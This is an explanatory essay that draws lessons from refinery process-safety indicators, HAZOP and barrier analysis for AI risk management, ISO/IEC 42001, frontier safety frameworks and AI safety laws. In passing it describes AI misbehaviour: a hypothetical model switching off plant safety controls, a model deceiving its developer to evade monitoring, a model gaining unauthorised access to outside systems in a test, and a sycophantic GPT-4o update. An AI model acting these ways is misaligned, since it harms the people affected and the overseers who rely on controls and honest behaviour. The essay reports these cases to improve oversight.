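The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is not always clear. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, pointed out that HSE's guide treats an alarm that fails a test as a leading indicator in some places and a lagging one in others. He thinks the label matters little and would rather ask whether technicians did the tests, how much of the equipment failed them, and how often equipment failed in real use. A refinery that tested every alarm on time would score perfectly on a measure of punctual testing, even if the tests found that a fifth of the alarms were broken.

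Hopkins would count failures in use first wherever they happen often enough to give a rate, because each one brings the plant closer to a major accident. He would use measures of testing and maintenance only where such failures are rare. Leaks at Texas City were frequent enough to give a rate. The yearly count rose by about 200 between 2002 and 2004, while chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by about 30. Either leaks had become more frequent or staff had become much better at reporting them, and managers had good reason to find out which.

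### Four tiers of events

In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute (API) published *Recommended Practice 754*, the national standard that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had called for. The standard, issued in a third edition in 2021, sorts indicators into four tiers. The thresholds below come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-supported engineering body.

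| Tier | What companies count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A death or an injury that keeps a worker off work, an official evacuation, a fire costing at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A recordable injury, a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000 |
| 3 | Near misses and demands on barriers | A process goes outside its safe limits |
| 4 | How well people carry out safety routines | Overdue repairs, missed inspections, incomplete training |

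Large releases of dangerous material count in Tier 1 or Tier 2 even if they cause no injuries or fire. A fall from a ladder doesn't count unless a release caused it. Under these rules, the overfilling during startups at Texas City would probably have counted in Tier 3, and some of the vapour clouds from the blowdown drum in Tier 1 or 2.

Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly, as a rate per 200,000 hours worked. They define their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures and do not publish the results. Outsiders can therefore compare how often refineries leak but not how well they maintain their barriers.

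Industry also had most of the influence over the definitions. The drafting committee's three labour members withdrew in August 2009, according to slides that its vice-chair, Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil, presented to the CSB. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the CSB accepted the standard but regretted that the committee had included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups.

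### Finding an accident before it happens

An indicator can track a barrier only if someone has thought to list it. One way to build that list is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. The team takes one section of the plant at a time, combines each guide word (such as "no" or "more") with a quantity like flow or temperature, and asks what could cause that deviation, what would follow and what would stop it.

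At Longford the useful combination was "no flow" of warm oil to the heat exchanger that broke:

- **Cause.** The circulation pumps stop.
- **Consequence.** Cold liquid keeps arriving, the steel becomes brittle, and returning warm oil can crack it.
- **Safeguards.** The operators have no current procedure, and most don't know the danger.
- **Action.** Stop the cold liquid automatically when the oil stops, and forbid anyone to restart the oil until the vessel has warmed slowly.

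The team would need to understand the steel and the flows, but would not need to have seen an exchanger break. The method depends on people tracing each deviation to its final consequences, and the teams at Texas City three times failed to do this. A team that takes deviations one at a time may also miss an accident caused by several at once.

Layer of protection analysis takes an accident scenario, often one from a HAZOP, and estimates whether the barriers against it are strong enough. Suppose that a control fault sends too much liquid into a vessel once every ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10, a simple cut-off switch fails 1 time in 10, and an automatic shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the vessel overflows at a rate of

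0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

or once in 100,000 years. The company compares this with a limit that it has set in advance and adds a barrier if the risk is too high. The analyst needs failure rates for the individual barriers, which come from tests and wider industry experience, but no record of overflows.

### When one cause disables every barrier

The multiplication assumes that the barriers do not fail together. Suppose instead that poor maintenance leaves all three disabled on 1 demand in 100, and that they otherwise fail independently as before. The rate becomes

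0.1 × [0.01 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01)] ≈ 0.001 per year

or about once in 1,000 years, which is a hundred times worse. The shared cause now accounts for 99 percent of the risk. Making the shutdown system ten times more reliable would reduce the total by less than 1 percent, and so would a fourth barrier that the same maintenance problem disables. To get back near the original estimate, the company would have to make the shared failure about a hundred times rarer.

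Testing one barrier at a time would hardly reveal the problem. The alarm response and the cut-off switch would each fail about 11 percent of the time instead of 10. The shutdown system would fail 2 percent of the time instead of 1, a difference that could take hundreds of tests to notice. Managers would learn more by asking what the barriers share, such as a sensor, a power supply, a group of technicians or a budget. Analysts are supposed to count only independent barriers, but two instruments with separate sensors and wiring may still depend on the same overworked crew.

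A cut in the maintenance budget can therefore weaken every barrier at once. This is a strong reason to extend management of change, the safety review done before an alteration, to budgets and staffing. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), BP did not carry out such reviews for its budget cuts, staff reductions and reorganisations at Texas City, and the disaster would have been less likely if it had. The CSB asked OSHA in 2007 to require these reviews. OSHA's federal rule still didn't require them in 2025, and the CSB classed OSHA's response as unacceptable. California has required reviews of organisational changes at its refineries since 2017.

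### Making the company argue its case

In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case, a document that identifies the installation's major hazards and argues, with evidence, that the controls are adequate. In Britain an operator may not run an offshore installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, so the company must show that its controls are adequate instead of waiting for an inspector to find a breach. The state of Victoria introduced a similar system for hazardous plants after Longford.

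It is hard to tell how much safety cases have helped. A country usually imposes them on a whole industry at once, which leaves no comparable group without them. Britain has had no offshore accident as deadly as Piper Alpha since, but such accidents were already so rare that a few decades without one are weak evidence.

Norway has somewhat better data. Like Britain, it expects offshore companies to show that they control their own risks, though it doesn't use the British system of formal acceptance. The regulator, Havtil, recorded 34 offshore near misses with major accident potential in 2025, not counting helicopters. The number has been stable since 2013, while an index that gives more weight to more dangerous incidents shows a long-term improvement.

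The same Norwegian figures show problems with maintenance, even though the near misses alone would give a manager no reason for concern. The backlog of preventive maintenance on permanent offshore installations nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and several installations missed their own schedules for safety-critical work. More than 40 percent of workers in Havtil's survey thought that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

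A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had left many hazards open or unclassified.

### Have serious releases become less common?

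US refineries have had fewer releases since they began counting them by the new standard, but most of the improvement came in the early years. These are API's five-year averages, in events per 200,000 hours worked:

| Years | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 0.0882 | 0.2215 |
| 2016–2020 | 0.0606 | 0.1624 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.0655 | 0.1605 |

From the first period to the last, the Tier 1 rate fell by 26 percent and the Tier 2 rate by 28 percent. API reports larger reductions, of 33 and 34 percent since 2012, but its starting figure averages only 2011 and 2012, and 2011 was the worst year in the series. API also says the averages have levelled off.

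Part of the fall in Tier 1 events may come from a change of definition. As Keim explains in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017), the second edition of the standard, published in April 2016, raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000. This moved some fires into Tier 2. Tier 1 events dropped from 147 in 2015 to 84 in 2016, the largest fall in any year. Tier 2 events also fell, from 290 to 260, although the reclassified fires alone would have raised them. Moving fires between tiers doesn't affect the combined rate, which was 27 percent lower in 2021–2025 than in 2011–2015. The second edition also changed some release thresholds, so even this comparison isn't perfect, but a real improvement seems likely.

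American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), another trade association, had data from more refineries in the early years. In AFPM's figures, the five-year average for Tier 1 fell by 41 percent between 2015 and 2022. AFPM's *Health & Safety* says that Tier 1 rates have been "cut in half over the last decade". For refining, this is true from 2011 to 2021, but from 2012 to 2022 the rate fell by only 31 percent.

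Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the indicators. Refineries also changed their equipment, working hours and training over these years, and there is no comparison group of similar refineries that didn't use the indicators.

It is even less clear that disasters have become rarer, because Tier 1 covers everything from a $100,000 fire to a disaster on the scale of Texas City. No US refinery accident has killed as many people since Texas City in 2005. But the industry had also gone about 20 years without a comparable death toll before then, since a 1984 accident at a Union Oil refinery near Chicago.

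Oil and gas producers worldwide have reported less improvement. *Monthly Reflections July 2026* (Frost, 2026) reports that the Tier 1 rate among members of their international association was flat in 2025 and the Tier 2 rate rose. *Monthly Reflections June 2026* (Frost, 2026) reports that the members' injury rate fell by 6 percent in 2025 while their rate of fatal accidents rose by 75 percent. Most of the 52 deaths were not process safety deaths, but a company that still judged its safety by the injury rate would have concluded that safety improved that year.

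### Too few events at a single site

The national figures include enough events to show a trend, but a single refinery has so few that its manager can't learn much from a year with none. In 2025 there were 77 Tier 1 events at 92 refineries, an average of 0.84 each. If events occur at random, a refinery with average risk has about a 43 percent chance of a year with none, and one with twice the average risk still has about a 19 percent chance.

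Adding Tier 2 events raises the average to 2.8 per refinery, which helps a little. A site needs the more frequent Tier 3 events and routine Tier 4 checks to track its own condition month by month. Hopkins compares using more frequent events to zooming in with a camera. A regulator may be able to use a country's fatality rate, a large company may need to count serious releases, and a single plant may have to count small leaks or alarms that fail their tests.

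Some warnings are too unusual to track with an indicator. Ice formed on normally hot pipes at Longford a month before the explosion, and no existing indicator would have counted it. Hopkins argues that companies need to collect and investigate such events even though they can't turn them into a rate.

### Under-reporting and bonuses

A count of small releases depends on people reporting them. Refineries could hardly hide a fire that closes a road, but they could overlook a small leak or underestimate its size. If they had become less willing to report small events, Tier 2 should have fallen faster than Tier 1. But refineries reported about 2.5 Tier 2 events for each Tier 1 event in both 2011–2015 and 2021–2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because the change in the fire threshold should have raised the ratio somewhat, and the comparison would not reveal refineries that under-reported both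 tiers.

The Baker Panel recommended that BP tie a significant part of managers' pay to process safety. Hopkins agrees that this would be an important step, because bonuses seemed to drive down the reported injury rate at Texas City. But he warns that tying pay to an indicator also gives people a reason to manage the indicator instead of the risk.

Measures of activity are especially easy to improve in this way. Without lying, a manager with a target for completed training can shorten the course, and one with a target for closed audit findings can accept weaker fixes. But a manager who wanted to reduce the number of failed alarms without repairing any would usually have to falsify a record. Hopkins therefore prefers to reward people for fewer equipment failures. He would investigate a poor score on an activity measure before penalising anyone, since the cause may be a lack of staff or money.

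He also suggests giving senior managers goals that match their jobs. A personnel manager has little control over gas leaks but can make sure safety-critical posts are filled, and the chief executive can judge without a formula whether that has happened.

IChemE cautions that neither lagging nor leading process safety measures predict the future. A measure can show that an alarm is failing more often, but even an honest one can't show when someone will need that alarm.

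### Known dangers since Texas City

By 2025 the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations as acceptably addressed. Some of the resulting changes were physical and did not depend on an indicator. API's new guidance keeps lightweight wooden trailers out of hazardous areas, and its revised standard on pressure relief requires safer alternatives to open vents where a vapour cloud could explode. Moving a trailer out of a hazardous area protects the people inside from explosions there, including ones that no hazard analysis identified.

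BP also appointed directors to oversee process safety and began tracking leaks, fires and overdue inspections. Yet in September 2022 two brothers died at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which BP operated. During a disturbance that set off thousands of alarms, liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, overflowed from one part of the plant into a drum meant for gas. The brothers were draining the drum when naphtha spilled onto the ground and its vapour ignited. The equipment differed from that at Texas City, but in both accidents liquid overfilled a vessel and flowed where it should not have. The CSB's investigators urged companies to build lessons from past accidents into their systems to prevent repeat failures such as overflows.

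A more recent disaster resembles the failures to act at Texas City more closely. On 26 May 2026 a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, burst and released about 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid, killing 11 people. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026), a contractor had found ten months earlier that the tank's wall was thinner than the safe minimum, and classed the tank as "not fit for continued service" unless the company corrected the problem. The contractor found large areas still too thin in October and again in February. The company did not make the recommended repairs, take the tank out of service or reduce the load on it. The CSB has not yet determined why the tank failed, but the inspections had identified a serious problem in advance, as a leading indicator should, and better measurement would have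 added little.

The public knows about these inspections because the CSB published them, and much of what outsiders learn about neglected barriers comes from its investigations. The agency is still active. In September 2026 it issued its final report on an explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Pennsylvania (WPXI, *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca*, 2026).

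The future of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is uncertain. Congress gave it $14 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026), but the White House proposed no funding for 2027, according to the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*. According to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*, this was the sixth attempt to close the agency across President Trump's two terms. Congress had rejected the earlier ones. In May 2026 a House subcommittee approved cutting the agency's funding by more than 41 percent rather than eliminating it.

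The CSB also has only two of its five seats filled, and Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* reports that both members' terms end in February 2027. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) describes rules under which a single remaining member could approve the agency's budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation.

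## What does an AI management system require, and what can it see?

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must identify the risks of its AI, control them, check the results and correct what goes wrong. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, from a bank with one chatbot to the developer of a leading model. It shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with the ISO standards for quality and information security. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged.

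The model in the earlier example usually works well but might, under unusual instructions, disable the safety controls of the plant it helps to run. Its developer could find this out from an incident, from a measurement, or because somebody thought of the possibility beforehand and looked for it. The parts of the standard differ in how they rely on these three ways of finding out.

| Part of the standard | What the organisation must do | What could bring the failure to its attention |
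|---|---|---|
| Context (clause 4) | Decide what its AI is for, whose needs matter and which activities the system covers | Imagination, if the boundary includes the plant |
| Leadership (5) | Set an AI policy, provide resources and have someone report to top management | Nothing directly, but this affects who hears about it |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | Identify risks, judge their consequences and likelihood, and rank them | Imagination |
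| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | Work out how the AI could affect people and societies | Imagination |
| Support (7) | Provide competent staff, training and records | Imagination, if someone on the staff knows the hazard |
| Operation (8) | Run the chosen controls, and repeat both assessments on a schedule and after significant changes | Imagination, prompted by a date or a change |
| Monitoring (9.1) | Choose what to measure, how and when | A measurement, if someone chose the right one |
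| Internal audit (9.2) | Check that the system follows the standard and the organisation's own rules | A record or test showing that a control doesn't work |
| Management review (9.3) | Have top management consider trends, audit results and unfinished actions | Incidents and measurements that others have reported |
| Continual improvement (10.1) | Keep making the system more suitable and effective | Whatever the other parts have turned up |
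| Corrective action (10.2) | Correct breaches of requirements and deal with their causes | An incident or a failed check |

### Looking ahead without an accident

The risk and impact assessments do not require anything to have gone wrong first. This is the best response to the criticism that the standard's continual improvement system can learn only from its failures.

The risk assessment must cover harm to individuals and societies as well as to the organisation, and the impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The accompanying guidance suggests recording predictable failures and their effects, and consulting outside researchers where necessary. It also mentions that AI malfunctions can kill people, with self-driving cars as an example.

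A developer could meet these requirements by carefully studying the plant model. Its engineers could use the guide words of a hazard and operability study to consider what would happen if the model sent no command, the wrong command or a command to the wrong equipment. They would soon see that a model with access to the safety controls can switch them off. They could then remove that access without having seen the model misuse it or knowing how likely misuse was.

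A developer could also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with much less. The US process safety rule lists recognised methods of hazard analysis, specifies who must be on the team and requires updates at least every five years. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves all of this to the organisation, and its introduction says it avoids specific guidance on management processes.

An annex gives some help with imagining what could go wrong by listing seven sources of risk: complex surroundings, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine learning data, hardware, the system's life cycle and the maturity of the technology. The last includes complacency about mature technology, a sensible warning after Texas City. But the list does not mention a model that deceives its developer or helps someone build a weapon. The list is not presented as complete, but a busy team may still treat it as a checklist.

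The requirement for competent staff may therefore matter more than the list. At Longford, the engineers who might have recognised the danger of cold steel had moved to Melbourne, and the site's well-documented management system did not make up for their absence.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

The organisation decides for itself which risks are acceptable, how to assess risks, and which controls to use to reduce them. The standard has 38 reference controls, and an organisation may leave out any of them if it gives a reason in a document called the statement of applicability. One permitted reason is that the organisation judged the control unnecessary in its risk assessment.

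If the risk assessment missed the danger, that reason will still look sound on paper. Much the same reasoning kept the level instruments at Texas City off the list of critical equipment.

The scoring method can also give low priority to a catastrophe that people have imagined. Suppose the developer scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, as many companies do. Billing errors happen every week and do little harm, so they score 5 × 2 = 10. Disabling the plant's safety controls would be a disaster but has never happened, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5, and the developer deals with the billing errors first.

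Suppose the billing errors cost $10,000 a week, or about half a million dollars a year, while the disaster would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million a year, about nineteen times that of the billing errors. The scale went wrong because the disaster's severity score was only two and a half times that of a week of billing errors, although the disaster would cost a million times as much.

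The standard neither prescribes nor clearly rules out such a scale. It requires repeated assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A company that used this scale every year would be consistent, but an auditor might object that the scale isn't valid.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own risk limits because a standard for every organisation that uses AI cannot have one limit for both a bakery's ordering software and every possible use of a frontier model. Offshore operators in Britain have similar freedom in their safety cases, but they have to persuade a regulator. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation's own management approves the risk treatment plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

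### What the checks would catch

The guidance on monitoring a model in use mostly covers ordinary performance, such as success rates, error rates, processing time and changes in the data. If the model gets 2 percent of its tasks wrong and one further task in ten million ends in disaster, the error rate rises to 2.00001 percent. The guidance also allows for deliberately feeding a system false data to test how it responds. This is more like testing a relief valve, and is more useful for rare failures if someone chooses the right false data.

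Corrective action starts with a nonconformity, which the standard defines as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. The organisation must deal with the consequences, determine the causes, find out whether similar problems exist or could occur, and review whether its remedy worked. If BP had done this after each vapour release from the blowdown drum, it would probably have learned a great deal.

But the corrective action only has to be "appropriate to the effects of the nonconformities encountered". A vapour cloud that drifts away without igniting has almost no effects. If the plant model tries to switch off a safety control and fails because an engineer has blocked its access, the attempt also has no effects, although it may be the only warning the developer gets. The US process safety rule handles this case better because it also requires investigation of serious near misses. A careful AI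 developer could investigate them too, but the standard does not clearly require it.

One of the 38 controls calls for a way to report concerns, which could pick up warnings that no measurement would. The guidance recommends anonymity, protection from reprisals and a route to senior management. An employee could use this channel to report something odd that fits no category, like the ice on the normally hot pipes at Longford.

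The management review may be the most useful part of the standard for dangers that people already know about. Top managers must consider the status of actions from earlier reviews, so unfinished work should keep coming back to them, but the standard sets no deadline for finishing it. A month before the Texas City explosion, BP's vice-presidents heard in person how much workers there feared a catastrophe, so a regular meeting might not have changed what they did.

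### What a certificate attests

Organisations can adopt the standard without being certified. To get a certificate, they pay an outside company, called a certification body, to audit their management system. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015) sets the general rules. A certificate is meant to show that the system meets the standard's requirements, works in practice and can consistently achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives. The rules state that auditors only take samples, so they cannot guarantee full conformity, and that the client's payment is a potential threat to their impartiality.

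ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) requires auditors to have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. That experience should be enough to tell whether a company follows its own risk process, but probably not to notice that a frontier developer has overlooked an unusual way for its model to fail.

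A client may also tell the auditors that some material is too sensitive to show them, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the system without that material, and refuse to proceed if it can't. It must not advise the same client on AI management. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the client to label its products as certified.

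Certification bodies limit what they attest to. On a certificate for Google's quality management system, which follows a different ISO standard, EY CertifyPoint (2026) disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation because its assessment relied on samples.

Several leading AI developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic received one from the certification body Schellman and described it as independent validation of a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists a management system that covers the company's consumer and business products and models. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Microsoft has one for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Amazon Web Services obtained one for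 four services in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings.

These certificates are reasonable evidence that the companies have people, procedures and a timetable for managing AI risk, but weak evidence about rare catastrophic failures. Google Cloud itself notes that the standard mandates no specific AI controls, so two certified companies may protect against the same danger very differently. A clean audit doesn't rule out a catastrophe either, since BP's auditors twice made no finding about the unit that later exploded.

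A certificate may cover a company's chat application but not a more capable model that only the company's staff use. BP's assessment of major accident risk in the Gulf of Mexico similarly left out hired rigs.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The developer first describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. It then tests whether the model has the necessary capability, and strengthens the safeguards if it does. This process doesn't require an incident to have occurred, but it does require someone to imagine the scenario and measure the capability.

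Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

This commitment addressed the problem that BP's safety staff had been unable to overcome. At Texas City, managers decided what to do about each warning after it arrived, when they could see the cost of acting but not the accident that acting might prevent. A framework can specify in advance what response a particular finding will require.

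Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved away from such "hard commitments". The phrase comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. A promise that a company can withdraw is weaker than a law, but withdrawing it in public has some downside for the company.

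Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports, and separately recommends what the whole industry should do. By Anthropic's list of versions, this was the fourth revision since February, and the May revision changed one of the policy's thresholds. Frequent revision may mean that the company is learning, but it also lets the people building a model move a limit as the model approaches it. They therefore need some equivalent of a management of change review for the policy itself.

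Other developers have similar documents. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Both list certain dangerous capabilities to test for and link the results to safeguards. The criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 also applies here, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

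### Laws aimed at catastrophe

GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. These laws limit developers' freedom somewhat, mainly by specifying which catastrophes they must consider and what they must disclose.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping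 its developer's or user's control. Developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally, even if they don't release them.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is close to a legal duty to report near misses, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks.

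The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue a company might lose by holding back a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings further duties. Developers can show that they meet these further duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

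A company that signs the chapter must assess four specified risks and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, justify this to the Commission's AI Office, and in most cases have independent evaluators test the model. The company proposes the limit, but someone outside the company can see the reasoning and object.

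Article 17 of the AI Act is closer to ISO/IEC 42001. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, so a model that helped to run a gas plant could well be one. The law defines the harms that count as those to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the company's own objectives.

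The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for many uses, because the supporting standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies had released prEN 18286, a draft standard written specifically for Article 17, for comment in October 2025. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it became a European standard in 2026, but certification to it does not by itself mean that a company complies with Article 17. A standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and then only for the requirements it covers.

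### Personal safety, process safety and AI

An AI management system resembles a personal safety programme in many ways. It covers a wide range of harms, most of them frequent enough to count, and much of its checking involves tracking trends and correcting causes. Frontier safety frameworks are more like process safety. They concern a few very severe events, start from scenarios instead of records, and put barriers in place before any such event has happened.

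The comparison is loose, partly because an injury rate does not measure the pressure in a vessel, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 allows a developer to put its worst scenario at the top of its risk assessment. The two kinds of programme can also support each other. Anthropic, for example, presented its certificate as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Article 17 does not fit clearly on either side, since it applies quality management methods to products that could kill people.

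Frequent and rare failures may also share more causes in AI than in a refinery. A model's everyday mistakes and its worst behaviour come from the same training, so the everyday mistakes might reveal something about the worst behaviour, though it is unclear how much.

Frontier frameworks also fall short of process safety in some ways. A refinery team examines the whole plant, section by section, while a framework usually covers a short list of dangers. Engineers can calculate how cold a vessel will get when the warm oil stops flowing, and they have decades of test data on how often valves and alarms fail. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

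Finally, some people try to make AI models misbehave, whereas nobody at Texas City was trying to make the tower overflow. People who do this search for combinations of instructions that ordinary use almost never produces. If one of them found a failure that happens once in ten million ordinary tasks and told others how to repeat it, that failure could become common within days.

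## Which AI measurements could mislead as injury rates did?

AI developers can take several measurements often, and the results usually improve from one model to the next. Like injury rates, these measurements are worth having, but only some catastrophic failures would show up in them.

| Measurement | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate (share of harmful requests a model turns down) | A model that explains how to make a weapon to anyone who asks | A model that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised one, or does harm that nobody requested |
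| User ratings | Dangerous advice that users recognise as bad | Harm that the user wants or doesn't notice, or that falls on other people |
| Hallucination rate (how often a model states falsehoods as fact) | A model that gives plant operators false readings | Accurate help for an attacker, or deliberate deception in rare situations |
| Benchmark scores (results on standard sets of questions or tasks) | A dangerous ability that the test covers | Whether the model would use that ability, and any danger the test leaves out |
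| Reported incidents | A kind of failure that has already happened and that somebody noticed | A disaster that has not happened yet, or a near miss that nobody noticed |

Refusal rates are probably closest to the injury rate, because they count as safety results and many models already have excellent ones. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), 11 of 22 models refused every request on one test, so the test could not show which of the 11 was safest. A model can also have a high refusal rate simply because it is strict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 134 models on eight safety tests and finds that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Strictness was almost unrelated (correlation 0.01) to the ability behind a well-known test of truthfulness.

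Accidents depend on how people use a model, which benchmark scores don't measure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of software used to select patients for extra medical care. It used the past cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Care for Black patients in the US had cost less than care for other patients with the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have exposed the mistake.

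Incident counts are hard to interpret even as trends. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports that the public AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. Injury rates account for hours worked, but nobody knows how much AI use produced those 233 incidents. Developers can also miss their own incidents. Anthropic learned only in August 2026 that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a test in January, because its first search of the records had not covered that test.

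### A release that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks had not stopped the release.

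The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said it felt "slightly off", but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. Staff had been discussing the risk, and researchers were studying related problems, but OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its hallucination and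 deception tests more to track progress.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable figures and a few uneasy impressions. It released the model because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just used the same kind of rating to train the model. A model that has learned to please users will naturally get good ratings from them.

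As at BP, a favorable measurement gave managers a reason to discount a warning, though the testers' warning was much vaguer than the ones BP's executives heard. OpenAI said it would now treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trial looks good. It added sycophancy tests to its checks and planned an optional early trial for volunteers. It also concluded that no launch is "small", and the same reasoning underlies management of change.

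OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because it appeared in the ordinary conversations of a great many users. The company finished the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Monitoring users after release is a good way to find faults like this one, but it can't prevent a disaster that is itself the first sign of a fault.

### When a safety score measures ability

Some safety scores improve mainly because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. The researchers scored 26 chat models for general ability, using 12 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, and compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

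| Safety test (higher score = safer) | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
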